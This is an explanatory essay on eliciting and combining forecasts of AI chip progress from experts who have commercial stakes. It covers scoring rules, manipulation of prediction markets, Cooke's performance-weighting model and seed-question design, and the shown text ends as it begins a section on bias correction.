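A broad question lets experts choose the meaning that suits them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted to know how relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley would develop, but nobody can score forecasts on a question that broad. Its researchers interviewed people on both sides, broke the question into measurable parts, and asked the interested parties and a forecasting crowd to predict each one.

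When the forecaster multiplies the parts together, small exaggerations compound, as in drug sales forecasts. The organiser can check for this by asking each expert separately for the total. If the parts imply a market twice the size of the expert's direct estimate, the organiser can ask which is wrong.

The parts of a forecast that resolve soon are especially useful. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) compared nine features of past forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones.

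For each quantity, it makes sense to ask for the low and high values before the median, so that experts don't settle on a favourite number and add a little on each side. The benefit seems small. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the order on 550 people in three experiments, with questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Those who gave their best estimate last missed by about 20 points on average, and those who gave it first missed by about 22. All nine comparisons pointed the same way, but only one was statistically significant. The order made no difference to calibration. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer with shares, but changing the order takes no extra work.

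Asking separately for each end of the range has better support. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less overconfident when they gave the two limits separately than when they gave a single 80% range. A forecaster could ask, "What growth rate are you 90% sure we will exceed?" and, on another page, "What growth rate are you 90% sure we will stay below?"

Experts should then challenge their own answers. One of the nuclear elicitations that Nemet and colleagues analysed took experts through six steps in which they imagined that the true cost lay outside their range. This was an online survey, so a forecaster who can't afford in-person interviews, which were associated with wider ranges, can at least use these steps.

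For experts with a commercial interest in a high forecast, the most useful question is why their employer's plan might fail. Babcock's two groups of students gave much closer estimates after listing the weaknesses of their own case. A chip engineer could be asked: "It is 2029 and your company's next chip is two years late. What went wrong?" Engineers who can't discuss their own product could explain what went wrong with the industry's last few delayed chips. Experts with an interest in a low forecast, such as purchasing managers, should instead be asked why supply or performance might grow faster than they expect.

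### Rewriting a poor hardware question

"How fast will AI chips improve by 2030?" leaves almost everything open. "Improve" could refer to speed, price or energy use. A seller can choose the best laboratory result and a buyer the average chip in its data centres. "By 2030" could mean the first day of the year or the last. These four questions are more usable:

| Question | Source that settles it | Ambiguity it removes |
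|---|---|---|
| Among AI chips sold to outside customers in 2030, what is the most 16-bit operations per second that a dollar will buy, as a multiple of the 2026 figure? Count only the price of the chip module. | Epoch AI's estimates on 30 June 2031 | Whose price counts, and whether it includes the server |
| What will be the highest number of 16-bit operations per second per watt for any AI chip on general sale on 31 December 2030? | Makers' data sheets, using maximum rated power | Whether a prototype or a typical power reading counts |
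| How much computing power will all the AI chips shipped in 2030 have, as a multiple of those shipped in 2026? | Epoch AI's estimates on 30 June 2031 | Whether unfinished processor dies count as chips |
| What is the probability that AMD will report, by 31 December 2027, that it has shipped MI500 chips to paying customers? | AMD's financial filings and earnings releases | Whether an announcement counts as a launch |

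Experts should answer the first three questions with a 10th, 90th and 50th percentile, in that order. The questions should specify 16-bit numbers, because chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers. The instructions should also exclude the higher speeds that makers quote for calculations that skip zeros. To help catch answers that confuse total growth with annual growth, the form can show that a fourfold increase over four years means growth of 41% a year.

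The fourth question resolves three years before the others, so it can also serve as a seed question for scoring the experts. AMD's staff are worth asking because they may already know much of the answer, but for the same reason, an expert who gets it right won't necessarily be as good at forecasting 2030.

A company can have some influence over the answer even when the question is precise. Because Epoch AI's estimates rely partly on chip makers' disclosures, a seller's optimistic statements could raise both the forecast and the figure later used to score it. The organiser should name a second source in advance, such as customs records or buyers' accounts, and decide how to settle any disagreement between the two.

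## Can payments make an interested expert report honestly?

If a question is clear enough to score, a forecaster can pay experts for accuracy. Suppose the question is whether AMD will report by the end of 2027 that it has shipped MI500 chips. If every expert gets the same fee, someone whose employer would like a high probability loses no money by giving one. If more accurate answers earn more, exaggerating lowers the expert's expected pay, though often by surprisingly little.

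### Proper scoring rules

Reducing the payment in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome encourages experts to exaggerate. An expert who thinks the chance is 60% can expect to earn the most by reporting 100%, because each point added to the forecast is more likely to raise the payment than to lower it.

Under a proper scoring rule, an expert with no other stake does best by reporting the true belief. The quadratic rule achieves this by squaring the distance. If r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the rule pays

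K[1 − (r − x)²]

where K is the largest possible payment. An expert whose true belief is p expects to receive

K[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = K[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

Multiplying out the squares gives the right-hand side, where only the last term depends on the report. That term is zero when r = p and lowers the expected payment otherwise, so an honest report earns the most on average, whatever the expert believes. If K is $10,000 and the expert believes the probability is 40%, reporting 40% earns $7,600 on average, while reporting 60% earns $7,200.

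Many other rules are proper, roughly one for every strictly convex function (a curve that bends upwards throughout). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that they all reward honesty but differ in how well they reward an expert for gathering more evidence first. For questions with several possible answers, *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) gives a version of the quadratic rule that doubles the probability placed on the correct answer and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

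Percentiles need their own rules, which the review *Forecasting* (2020) also covers. For a 90th percentile, the organiser could deduct $9 for each point the outcome is above the expert's figure and $1 for each point it is below. The expert then does best by giving an honest 90th percentile.

### When a higher answer is worth money

Now suppose the expert also gains b dollars per unit of reported probability, or b/100 per percentage point. The expected total is

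K[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] + br

Raising the report brings in b per unit and costs 2K(r − p) per unit in expected payment. The two balance when

r = p + b/(2K)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If K is $10,000 and each percentage point is worth $20 to the expert, b is $2,000 and the expert exaggerates by ten points. Raising K to $100,000 cuts the exaggeration to one point.

For an engineer answering an anonymous survey, b is probably close to zero, so a modest payment would be enough. But suppose a forecast ten points higher would add $1 million to the value of a chief executive's shares. Then b is $10 million, and limiting the exaggeration to one point would require a K of $500 million.

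### A decision that depends on a threshold

Often the exact forecast matters less than whether it reaches a threshold. Suppose a government will subsidise a chip plant if an expert puts the chance of a shortage at t = 50% or more. The expert believes the chance is p = 40% and would gain from the subsidy. Reporting exactly 50% is enough to secure it, at an expected cost to the expert of K(t − p)². If K is $10,000, that cost is $100, so the expert comes out ahead by misreporting whenever the subsidy is worth more than $100 to them.

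The expert's gain on shares can easily be larger than that. In an invented example, if the expert holds $300,000 of the employer's stock and the subsidy would raise the price by 1%, the gain is $3,000. Even a 0.04% rise, worth $120, would make lying profitable.

| Expert's true belief | Expected cost of reporting 50% when K is $10,000 | K needed to match a $3,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $400 | $75,000 |
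| 40% | $100 | $300,000 |
| 45% | $25 | $1.2 million |
| 49% | $1 | $30 million |

A large panel gives each expert less reason to lie. If the government averages twenty forecasts, one expert has to add 20 points to move the average by one, at an expected cost of $400. If a single answer has only a 1% chance of changing the decision, the $3,000 gain has an expected value of $30, which is less than the $100 expected cost of adding ten points. This protection disappears if colleagues coordinate, because twenty experts who each add ten points move the average by ten, at an expected cost of $100 each.

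### A stake in the event itself

An AMD engineer's shares will be worth more if the MI500 ships on time. Although the engineer's forecast can't change the shipping date, owning the shares can distort that forecast unless the engineer values every dollar equally. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints Kadane and Winkler's 1988 analysis, which shows that a stake in an event can have this effect on anyone who doesn't value every dollar equally.

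Suppose the engineer will have $300,000 if the chip ships on time and $200,000 if it is late, and thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar to the engineer is inversely proportional to their wealth. A dollar is then worth 1.5 times as much to them if the chip is late. The engineer would therefore like the forecasting payment to be larger in that case, and can arrange this by reporting a lower probability that the chip ships on time. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is about 40%. So a shareholder may sound more pessimistic than they are, whereas most people would correct for excess optimism.

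Smaller payments don't solve this. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that an expert's attitude to risk can be ignored if the payments are small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, add the condition that the rest of the expert's wealth must not depend on the event. In the example, the best report stays at about 40% however small K becomes. Paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize removes the effect of attitudes to risk, but only for experts with no other stake in the event.

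Few engineers would go to this trouble for a survey fee. The result matters more for large payments, which are also needed to outweigh an expert's interest in a decision.

### Deducting the expert's benefit

Boutilier proposes a compensation rule for experts who care about the decision:

payment = proper score − expert's benefit from the decision taken

The expert gains from the decision but loses the same amount from the payment. This leaves only the proper score, so honesty is best again. In the subsidy example, the organiser deducts $3,000 whenever the government grants the subsidy. An engineer who lies to secure it gains $3,000 on the shares, loses $3,000 from the payment and ends up $100 worse off because lying lowers the expected score. Boutilier proves that any payment that makes honesty optimal for such an expert must have this form.

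The organiser has to know what every possible decision is worth to the expert under every outcome. The expert must be able to check afterwards what the government decided, but doesn't need to know the threshold beforehand. The expert must also want to take part. Someone who thinks the subsidy will probably go ahead anyway may prefer to stay silent and avoid the deduction. To prevent this, the organiser has to ensure that an honest answer leaves the expert at least as well off, on average, as their favourite decision would. The $10,000 rule does this when the benefit is $3,000. If the benefit were $300,000, the organiser could have to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars whenever the government refused the subsidy.

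If the organiser knows the benefits only roughly, some lying can still pay. Suppose each benefit lies somewhere in a range of width δ, and the organiser always deducts the midpoint. Boutilier shows that the expert can then gain at most δ by misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, a lie of size d costs Kd², so no lie larger than

√(δ/K)

is worth telling. With K at $10,000 and a range $100 wide, the limit is ten points. If the subsidy could be worth anything from $2,000 to $4,000 to the expert, the limit is 45 points, which is hardly a limit at all, and reducing it to five points would take a K of $800,000.

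That is the worst case, and a lie harms the decision-maker only if it changes the decision. An expert who moves the forecast from 49% to 50% may win the subsidy, but the government was nearly indifferent at that level. Boutilier therefore suggests setting the steepest penalties around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm. It is cheaper still to pick experts who have little at stake or who want the same decision as the organiser.

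The rule works better for a government hiring an adviser than for an AI forecaster. A published forecast of chip output reaches investors, ministers and rival companies, and nobody can list how each of them will respond or work out what those responses are worth to one engineer.

### Practical obstacles

If the organiser asks experts what they stand to gain and deducts that amount from the fee, an expert who knows about the deduction has a reason to declare nothing, so asking doesn't supply the missing numbers. Boutilier mentions preliminary results suggesting that an organiser who acts on the best available forecast can't generally get honest answers about both the forecast and the interest.

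Some employers may forbid staff to take outside fees, or may want to approve their answers. Where fees are banned, donations to charity might be allowed instead. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found that forecasts were very well calibrated on Manifold, a site where users could give their winnings to charity and compete on leaderboards. But those users forecast as a hobby, and probably few of them owned chip shares whose value depended on the answer.

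Payments for long-range forecasts also arrive late. An expert who discounts future money at 10% a year values a $100 penalty ten years away at $39, while a gain from influencing today's investors arrives at once. The expert may also doubt that the organiser will still exist by then. Paying only for questions that resolve within two years avoids the long delay, but an expert who forecasts carefully for 2027 could still exaggerate about 2035 without a penalty.

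The $10,000 rule is also expensive. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% collects $7,500, and an expert who honestly reports 40% expects $7,600. Twenty experts would cost about $150,000 per question, mostly for taking part. The organiser could deduct a flat $7,000 from everyone without changing the incentives, but then an expert who said 90% and was wrong would owe $5,100. Lowering K to $167, LEAP's basic fee for a whole survey, would reduce the expense, but crossing the threshold in the subsidy example would then cost the expert only $1.67.

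### Does paying for accuracy change what experts believe?

Payments address reporting distortion but only weakly address belief distortion, because a proper scoring rule rewards experts for reporting what they believe, even if they have wrongly talked themselves into it. If loyalty has raised an engineer's private estimate from 33% to 38%, the engineer will expect to earn the most by reporting 38%. Payment can correct that estimate only by making the engineer look at the evidence again.

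In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students price charts and asked them to predict a later price of wheat. Some played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and others played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Nobody could influence the price, and everyone received a bonus for accuracy. The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce the gap.

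That average leaves out 13 students who admitted deliberately skewing their answers. Including them lowers the gap to £390, as you would expect if some were hedging like the AMD engineer.

A later study failed to replicate this finding and found pessimism instead, according to *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's own five experiments, 1,714 people identified patterns on a screen, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less accurate when the correct answer was the unpleasant one. This wishful thinking disappeared when the researchers framed the money as a possible gain. If the same is true of chip forecasts, an engineer who will lose a job if the product fails may be more prone to wishful thinking than a shareholder hoping for a windfall.

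Engelmann and colleagues also varied the accuracy bonus, by as much as 200-fold. Higher pay made no difference to wishful thinking in three experiments where extra effort barely improved accuracy. In a fourth, participants could study the pattern for as long as they liked, and higher pay reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Payments should therefore help more when a hardware expert can check something, such as recent yields or delivery times, than when the question is about the price of chips in 2035, where there is much less to check.

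### Can traders correct each other?

A prediction market pays for accuracy without anyone having to know the traders' interests. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if, say, AMD ships the MI500 by the deadline, and a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. An AMD employee who pushes the price to 60 cents to help the company has to overpay for contracts, and anyone who knows the price is too high can profit by selling to them.

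In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders a bonus for higher prices. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders knew which way the manipulators would push prices and allowed for it, which made the manipulation ineffective. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses a theoretical model to show that manipulators can even be useful. In the model, traders who are unsure what price a manipulator wants can make more money from good information, so they have more reason to acquire it.

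There are two reasons to be cautious about the 2006 result. First, it built on a market design from 1988, and *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) describes a larger replication of the 1988 study that largely failed. Markets with somewhat different features did combine traders' information well. Second, the manipulators in 2006 lost their own money when they traded badly, which limited how much they were willing to manipulate.

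Deck and colleagues removed that limit. Eight traders each received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. In most rounds, a manipulator who knew the answer joined them. The manipulator held a third of the money in the market and earned more when a group of observers bet less accurately. The correlation between average prices and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 in the session without manipulators and 0.02 in the session with them. The researchers deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each kind, so the experiment shows that a market can fail completely but doesn't show that it usually will.

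Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 real markets on Manifold, randomly pushing some up by five percentage points and others down by five, and leaving the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets therefore started at about ten points. It was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after sixty days. Markets with many traders recovered faster, undoing 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% in markets with few. Recovery also seemed faster when another forecasting site had asked the same question, perhaps because traders could see an independent estimate. The sample left out markets that were expensive to move, so larger markets may resist better, but a company with a commercial interest could push more than once.

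Hardware questions are difficult for prediction markets because the people who know enough to correct a bad price on ASML's output mostly work for ASML, its customers or its suppliers. Their employers may not let them trade on what they know. Decision-makers may also distrust the price. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers who merely suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they ignored useful prices.

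### Scoring answers without an outcome

Some questions resolve too late, or too vaguely, for any of these payments to work. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, scores experts against each other instead. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose everyone on a panel predicts an even split on whether a new kind of transistor will be in mass production by 2040, and 60% then say "yes". Each expert who said "yes" gets ln(60/50), or 0.18 points, and each who said "no" gets ln(40/50), or −0.22. Experts also earn points for predicting the split accurately. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who honestly says "yes" will usually expect "yes" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.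 Prelec showed that honesty is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest, provided the group is large and its members started from the same background beliefs.

The method does not correct a bias that the whole group shares. The score depends only on the panel's answers, so it is the same whether or not the transistor reaches mass production. If commercial interest raises the share of "yes" answers from 40% to 60%, and everyone correctly predicts 60%, both answers earn zero and nobody is penalized for optimism. Honesty also may not be the best choice for an engineer who expects colleagues to repeat the company's schedule. And the payment must still outweigh any private gain from saying "yes", as it must under the quadratic rule.

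Adding outsiders to the panel would make its answers less uniform, but it would also make the assumption of shared background beliefs less plausible. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) uses the same assumption to show that better-informed people can expect higher scores when they predict something unknown. Chip-company staff and academics have spent years reading different evidence, often with different hopes for what it would show. If they disagree for that reason, a high score might go to whoever best understands the panel, even if someone else understands transistors better.

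## How can past accuracy be turned into weights?

Once some questions have resolved, a forecaster can use performance weighting, which gives the experts who were more accurate more influence over the combined forecast. The usual alternative is to weight all experts equally. Performance weighting is attractive when experts have commercial interests, because the forecaster doesn't need to know what anyone stands to gain. An engineer who keeps overestimating chip output loses influence whether or not commercial interest is the cause.

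The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the "classical model", at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes its use in studies of nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

### Scoring an expert

Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the forecaster cares about, such as how fast price-performance will grow until 2035. The seed questions come from the same field, and their answers are ones the forecaster knows or will soon learn but the experts shouldn't know. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

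Those three numbers divide the possible outcomes into four intervals. If the expert's percentiles are right, 5% of outcomes should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p and the actual shares s. The model measures the gap between them as

I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s,p) is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. With N seed questions, the forecaster calculates 2N·I(s,p). For an expert whose percentiles are right and whose outcomes are independent, this number roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least this large by chance.

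Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the outcomes fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the intervals. Then I(s,p) is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), which is 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and chance would produce a value at least that large 83% of the time.

| Outcomes in the four intervals | 2N·I(s,p) | Calibration score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | As close to the expected shares as ten questions allow |
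| 0, 3, 6, 1 | 2.4 | 0.49 | Slight underestimation |
| 0, 2, 4, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 | Steady underestimation |
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | 12.4 | 0.006 | Steady overestimation |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | No bias, but ranges far too narrow |

The score penalizes bias whatever its cause. A buyer who understates demand to get lower prices and an academic who works from old data will both score 0.006 if their outcomes fall 0, 2, 4, 4. But a low score doesn't prove that an expert is biased, since the overconfident expert in the last row scores even lower. The forecaster has to look at the counts to see which problem an expert has.

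Ten questions are also too few to detect a mild bias. The second-row expert's estimates were too low on seven of the ten questions, yet the expert still scores 0.49. With twenty questions and the same proportions, the score would only fall to 0.19. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, add that the chi-square approximation is not very good with so few questions, so the score can detect only large differences between experts.

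Some other scores would not detect the bias. Nane and Cooke tested one that depends on how far each outcome lies from the expert's median, in either direction. It gives the same result to an expert whose outcomes all fall at the 40th percentile as to one whose outcomes are split evenly between the 40th and 60th. A forecaster worried about commercial interest wants to distinguish these experts, because the first is consistently too high and the second isn't.

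### From scores to weights

An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore measures how concentrated each forecast is. The analyst takes a range wide enough to cover every expert's answers, with a 10% margin at each end, and compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that range:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the range that the expert's interval i takes up. If the range runs from 0% to 100% annual growth, an expert who gives 20%, 35% and 50% scores 0.80. An expert whose estimates span half that width, from 27.5% to 42.5%, scores 1.41. The model averages each expert's score over all the seed questions.

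The expert's weight is then

weight = calibration score × information score

if the calibration score reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The forecaster divides each weight by the total, so that they add up to one. Suppose the expert who scored 0.83 for calibration scores 0.80 for information, and the one who scored 0.006 scores 1.41. Their weights are about 99% and 1%. Calibration dominates because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information rarely differs by more than a factor of a few.

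The theory behind the model requires a cutoff but doesn't determine its value. Analysts usually choose the value that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, mentions that some practitioners set it low enough for every expert to keep some weight, which is inconsistent with the theory but has worked well in practice.

The choice matters because the best-scoring cutoff often leaves only one expert. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes a panel of eleven experts on invasive fish in Lake Erie, two of them from a commercial fishing association. The model gave all the weight to one expert. On a hardware panel, that person could be a chip-company engineer with a lot of stock.

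Dropping a few seed questions can also easily change which expert gets the most weight. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight for at least one set, and seven of them received all of it for some sets and none for others.

### Does performance weighting work?

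Ideally, researchers would test the weights on the target questions, but people usually consult experts because those questions will take too long to resolve. Researchers instead set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and repeating the test for every possible split. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. When they also counted splits with fewer questions for setting the weights, it did better in 23. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42.

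"Beat" here means a higher value for calibration multiplied by information. On the test questions in the 49 studies, performance weighting had a lower average calibration score than equal weighting (0.43 versus 0.54), but it scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower. Colson and Cooke found that it roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. The lower calibration is worth accepting for someone who needs a usable range, but a forecaster whose main worry is that the whole panel leans one way may prefer the wider range from equal weighting.

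There is some evidence that performance weighting also improves the central forecasts. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million test predictions. These predictions all come from recombining a few dozen studies, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

Most of the available improvement may not require weights. Many forecasters average the experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error of this method was 1.46 times that of averaging the experts' whole distributions equally and then taking the median, and 1.65 times that of using performance weights. So averaging whole distributions gave most of the gain. Performance weights cut the remaining error by about 12%, but they had the advantage of being tested on the same questions used to set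 them.

One of their examples shows why the first step helps. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

### The dispute over weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly, and whether its advantage holds on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

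The first worry arises even with an insider who knows the answers to all ten seed questions. If the insider sets the ranges so that five outcomes fall in each of the two middle intervals, the score is 0.55. Deliberately misplacing two ranges, one too high and one too low, raises it to 0.83. Under the model, honesty is guaranteed to be the better strategy only in the long run, over many questions.

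To test the second, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Colson and Cooke report that others who used this approach found a significant advantage for performance weighting in a sample of 28 studies but none in a later sample of 40.

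Cooke replied that removing single questions is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five of each. The experts have done equally well, so the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second on the remaining tosses. The combined forecast for heads then rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the removed tail. The same thing happens whichever toss is removed, because removing a question always favours whoever got it wrong. When Cooke instead divided the questions in half and used each half to predict the other, performance weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

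The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a more basic objection, that stable differences in expertise are too hard to measure. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply, said they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments would settle the question.

Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether the differences between experts are noise. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members a thousand times. If no expert is really better than the others, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, when chance would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the differences might be noise in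 about a fifth of the studies.

This is a good answer to the claim that experts don't differ, but it doesn't show that an expert who does well on seed questions will do well on the target questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over if something specific to the seed questions caused the differences.

Evidence from real forecasts is weaker. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used data from a US intelligence forecasting tournament. Each year from the third onwards, they put the previous year's best forecasters in one group, and that group did best again. Giving its members performance weights improved the forecasts slightly further, but neither difference was statistically significant.

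Economists are puzzled that a simple average of forecasts often beats one weighted by past errors. The usual reason given is that the weights are estimated with error, but Elliott and Liao (2025) point out in *Combining Forecasts* that this explanation works only if even the best possible weights would improve little on the simple average. A forecaster with ten seed questions and a panel of similar experts should expect little from performance weighting. The case for it is stronger when a few experts are clearly good and others clearly bad. That seems common, since about three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data had calibration scores below 0.05.

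The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of experts. For the ice-sheet panel, Nane and Cooke found that the questions explained 55% of the variation in where outcomes fell within the experts' ranges, while the experts explained less than 2%. Seed questions taken only from the recent AI boom would favour optimists, whatever the reason for their optimism.

### When nothing is at stake in the seed questions

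None of these results deals with a problem specific to interested experts. A commercial interest distorts answers that the expert or employer cares about, so seed questions with nothing at stake won't reveal it. For example, the Lake Erie panel had to estimate what share of a white bass's diet is fish, and a fishing association has little reason to prefer one answer. An expert could do very well on such questions and still be badly biased about whether an invasive fish will ruin the fishery.

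Performance weighting can then make the forecast worse. Suppose a panel of ten includes a chip-company engineer who adds ten points to an honest estimate of growth to 2035. Under equal weighting, this raises the average by one point. If the engineer knows the industry well and earns 60% of the weight by answering neutral seed questions accurately, the same addition raises the average by six points. An expert who understands the method could do this deliberately, by answering the seed questions honestly to gain weight and then biasing the answer to a target question that nobody can score for years.

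The seed questions should therefore resemble the target questions in what the experts stand to gain. The four kinds below are a proposal for hardware panels.

| Kind of seed | Example | Interest it shares with long-range questions | How an insider could know or control the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | How many days after the announced date will a new AI chip reach a paying customer? | Sellers want customers to wait for their next chip | Staff know the real schedule, and the company can ship a few early units to meet the date |
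| Delivered performance | What share of its advertised 16-bit speed will the chip reach on a fixed test? | Sellers want price-performance to look high | Staff have run similar tests, and the company can tune its software for this one |
| Power draw | How many watts will a server use during that test? | Sellers want their chips to look efficient | Staff have measurements, and the company can limit power through an update |
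| Quarterly output | How many AI chips will a named company ship next quarter? | Sellers want demand to look strong, and buyers want it to look weak | Staff can see the orders, and managers can move shipments between quarters |

The seeds have to match the particular target question. If the panel will forecast Chinese chip production for a decision on export controls, some seeds should be about Huawei's output over the next year, because Nvidia's staff have the same interest in a high answer to both questions. A seed about Nvidia's own output wouldn't reveal that bias.

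The time horizon of the seed questions also matters, because knowing this quarter's orders doesn't help an expert forecast 2035. Seeds that resolve in two or three years are a better guide, but the forecaster has to wait for the answers. A panel that meets every year could build up a record, so that questions asked in 2027 about 2029 help set the weights for the 2029 panel. Still, a three-year seed would test only part of what an expert needs to know for an eight-year forecast.

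### Inside knowledge and control

Seed questions chosen to match the stakes of the forecast will include some about the experts' own companies, and the experts may already know those answers. Suppose an AMD engineer answers six seed questions about other companies, and the four intervals, from lowest to highest, contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the outcomes. The engineer has clearly underestimated, and the calibration score is 0.014. Adding four questions about AMD products whose answers the engineer knows, so that those outcomes fall in the middle two intervals, raises the score to 0.06, enough to pass a cutoff of 0.05. The engineer's very narrow ranges on those four questions also raise the information score. Knowing AMD's schedule for next year therefore gives the engineer more influence over the forecast for 2035.

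Leaving out questions about an expert's own employer would solve this, but the expert's record on competitors may show the opposite bias. AMD's staff, for example, have an interest in AMD's chips looking early and Nvidia's looking late, which may bias their forecasts of Nvidia's launch dates. It is better to keep both kinds of question and score them separately. The forecaster can also ask about a launch before the company has a working prototype, when even its staff can't be sure of the date, and let experts mark any question whose answer they have already seen.

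A company's control over the outcome is harder to deal with, because the company can make a bad forecast come true. If its chief executive predicts shipments by December, it can send twenty chips to a friendly customer just before the deadline. Precise thresholds help, since a question about the first 10,000 chips shipped is much harder to satisfy this way than one about the first chip.

Power draw and delivered performance have an advantage as test questions because the forecaster can rent a server and measure them privately before asking anyone, so nobody can then change the answer. Cooke and colleagues recommend looking for existing but unpublished measurements, and a data-centre operator might supply them for many chips at once. Staff at the chip's maker may still have a good idea of the result, so the best test of them is a workload they have no reason to have tried.

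Seed questions about hardware are also less independent than the model assumes. A surge in demand raises output at Nvidia, AMD and TSMC together, so ten questions about quarterly shipments may contain little more information than four unrelated ones. If so, the forecaster should set N to four in the formula. An expert whose outcomes fall 0, 2, 4, 4 would then score 0.17 instead of 0.006, and could keep some weight after being surprised by one boom.

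Even well-matched seeds are better for detecting sincere bias than deliberate exaggeration. The forecaster can avoid saying which questions will count, but experts can guess that the 2027 answers will be scored long before the 2035 ones, so they can answer the first honestly and exaggerate the second. Capping each person's weight limits the damage. With a cap of 20%, the engineer who adds ten points to the 2035 forecast can raise the average by no more than two. Colleagues at the same company may make similar errors, so the forecaster should cap their combined weight too.

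## How can the remaining bias be estimated and removed?

Performance weighting changes how much each expert counts, but it doesn't change their forecasts. If all the experts from chip companies forecast too much growth, shifting weight among them won't lower the average much. Whoever combines the forecasts then has to adjust them directly.

In an invented panel, eight people who work for chip vendors expect price-performance to grow 40% a year until 2035, and four academics expect 28%. Because growth compounds, logarithms are easier to work with. Growth of 40% a year is ln(1.40), or 0.336, in log growth, and 28% is 0.247. The plain average of all twelve is 0.307, or 36% a year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes 22.5 years.

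### Learning from past errors

The simplest useful model treats each past error as a sum:

log forecast − log outcome = group offset + personal offset + noise

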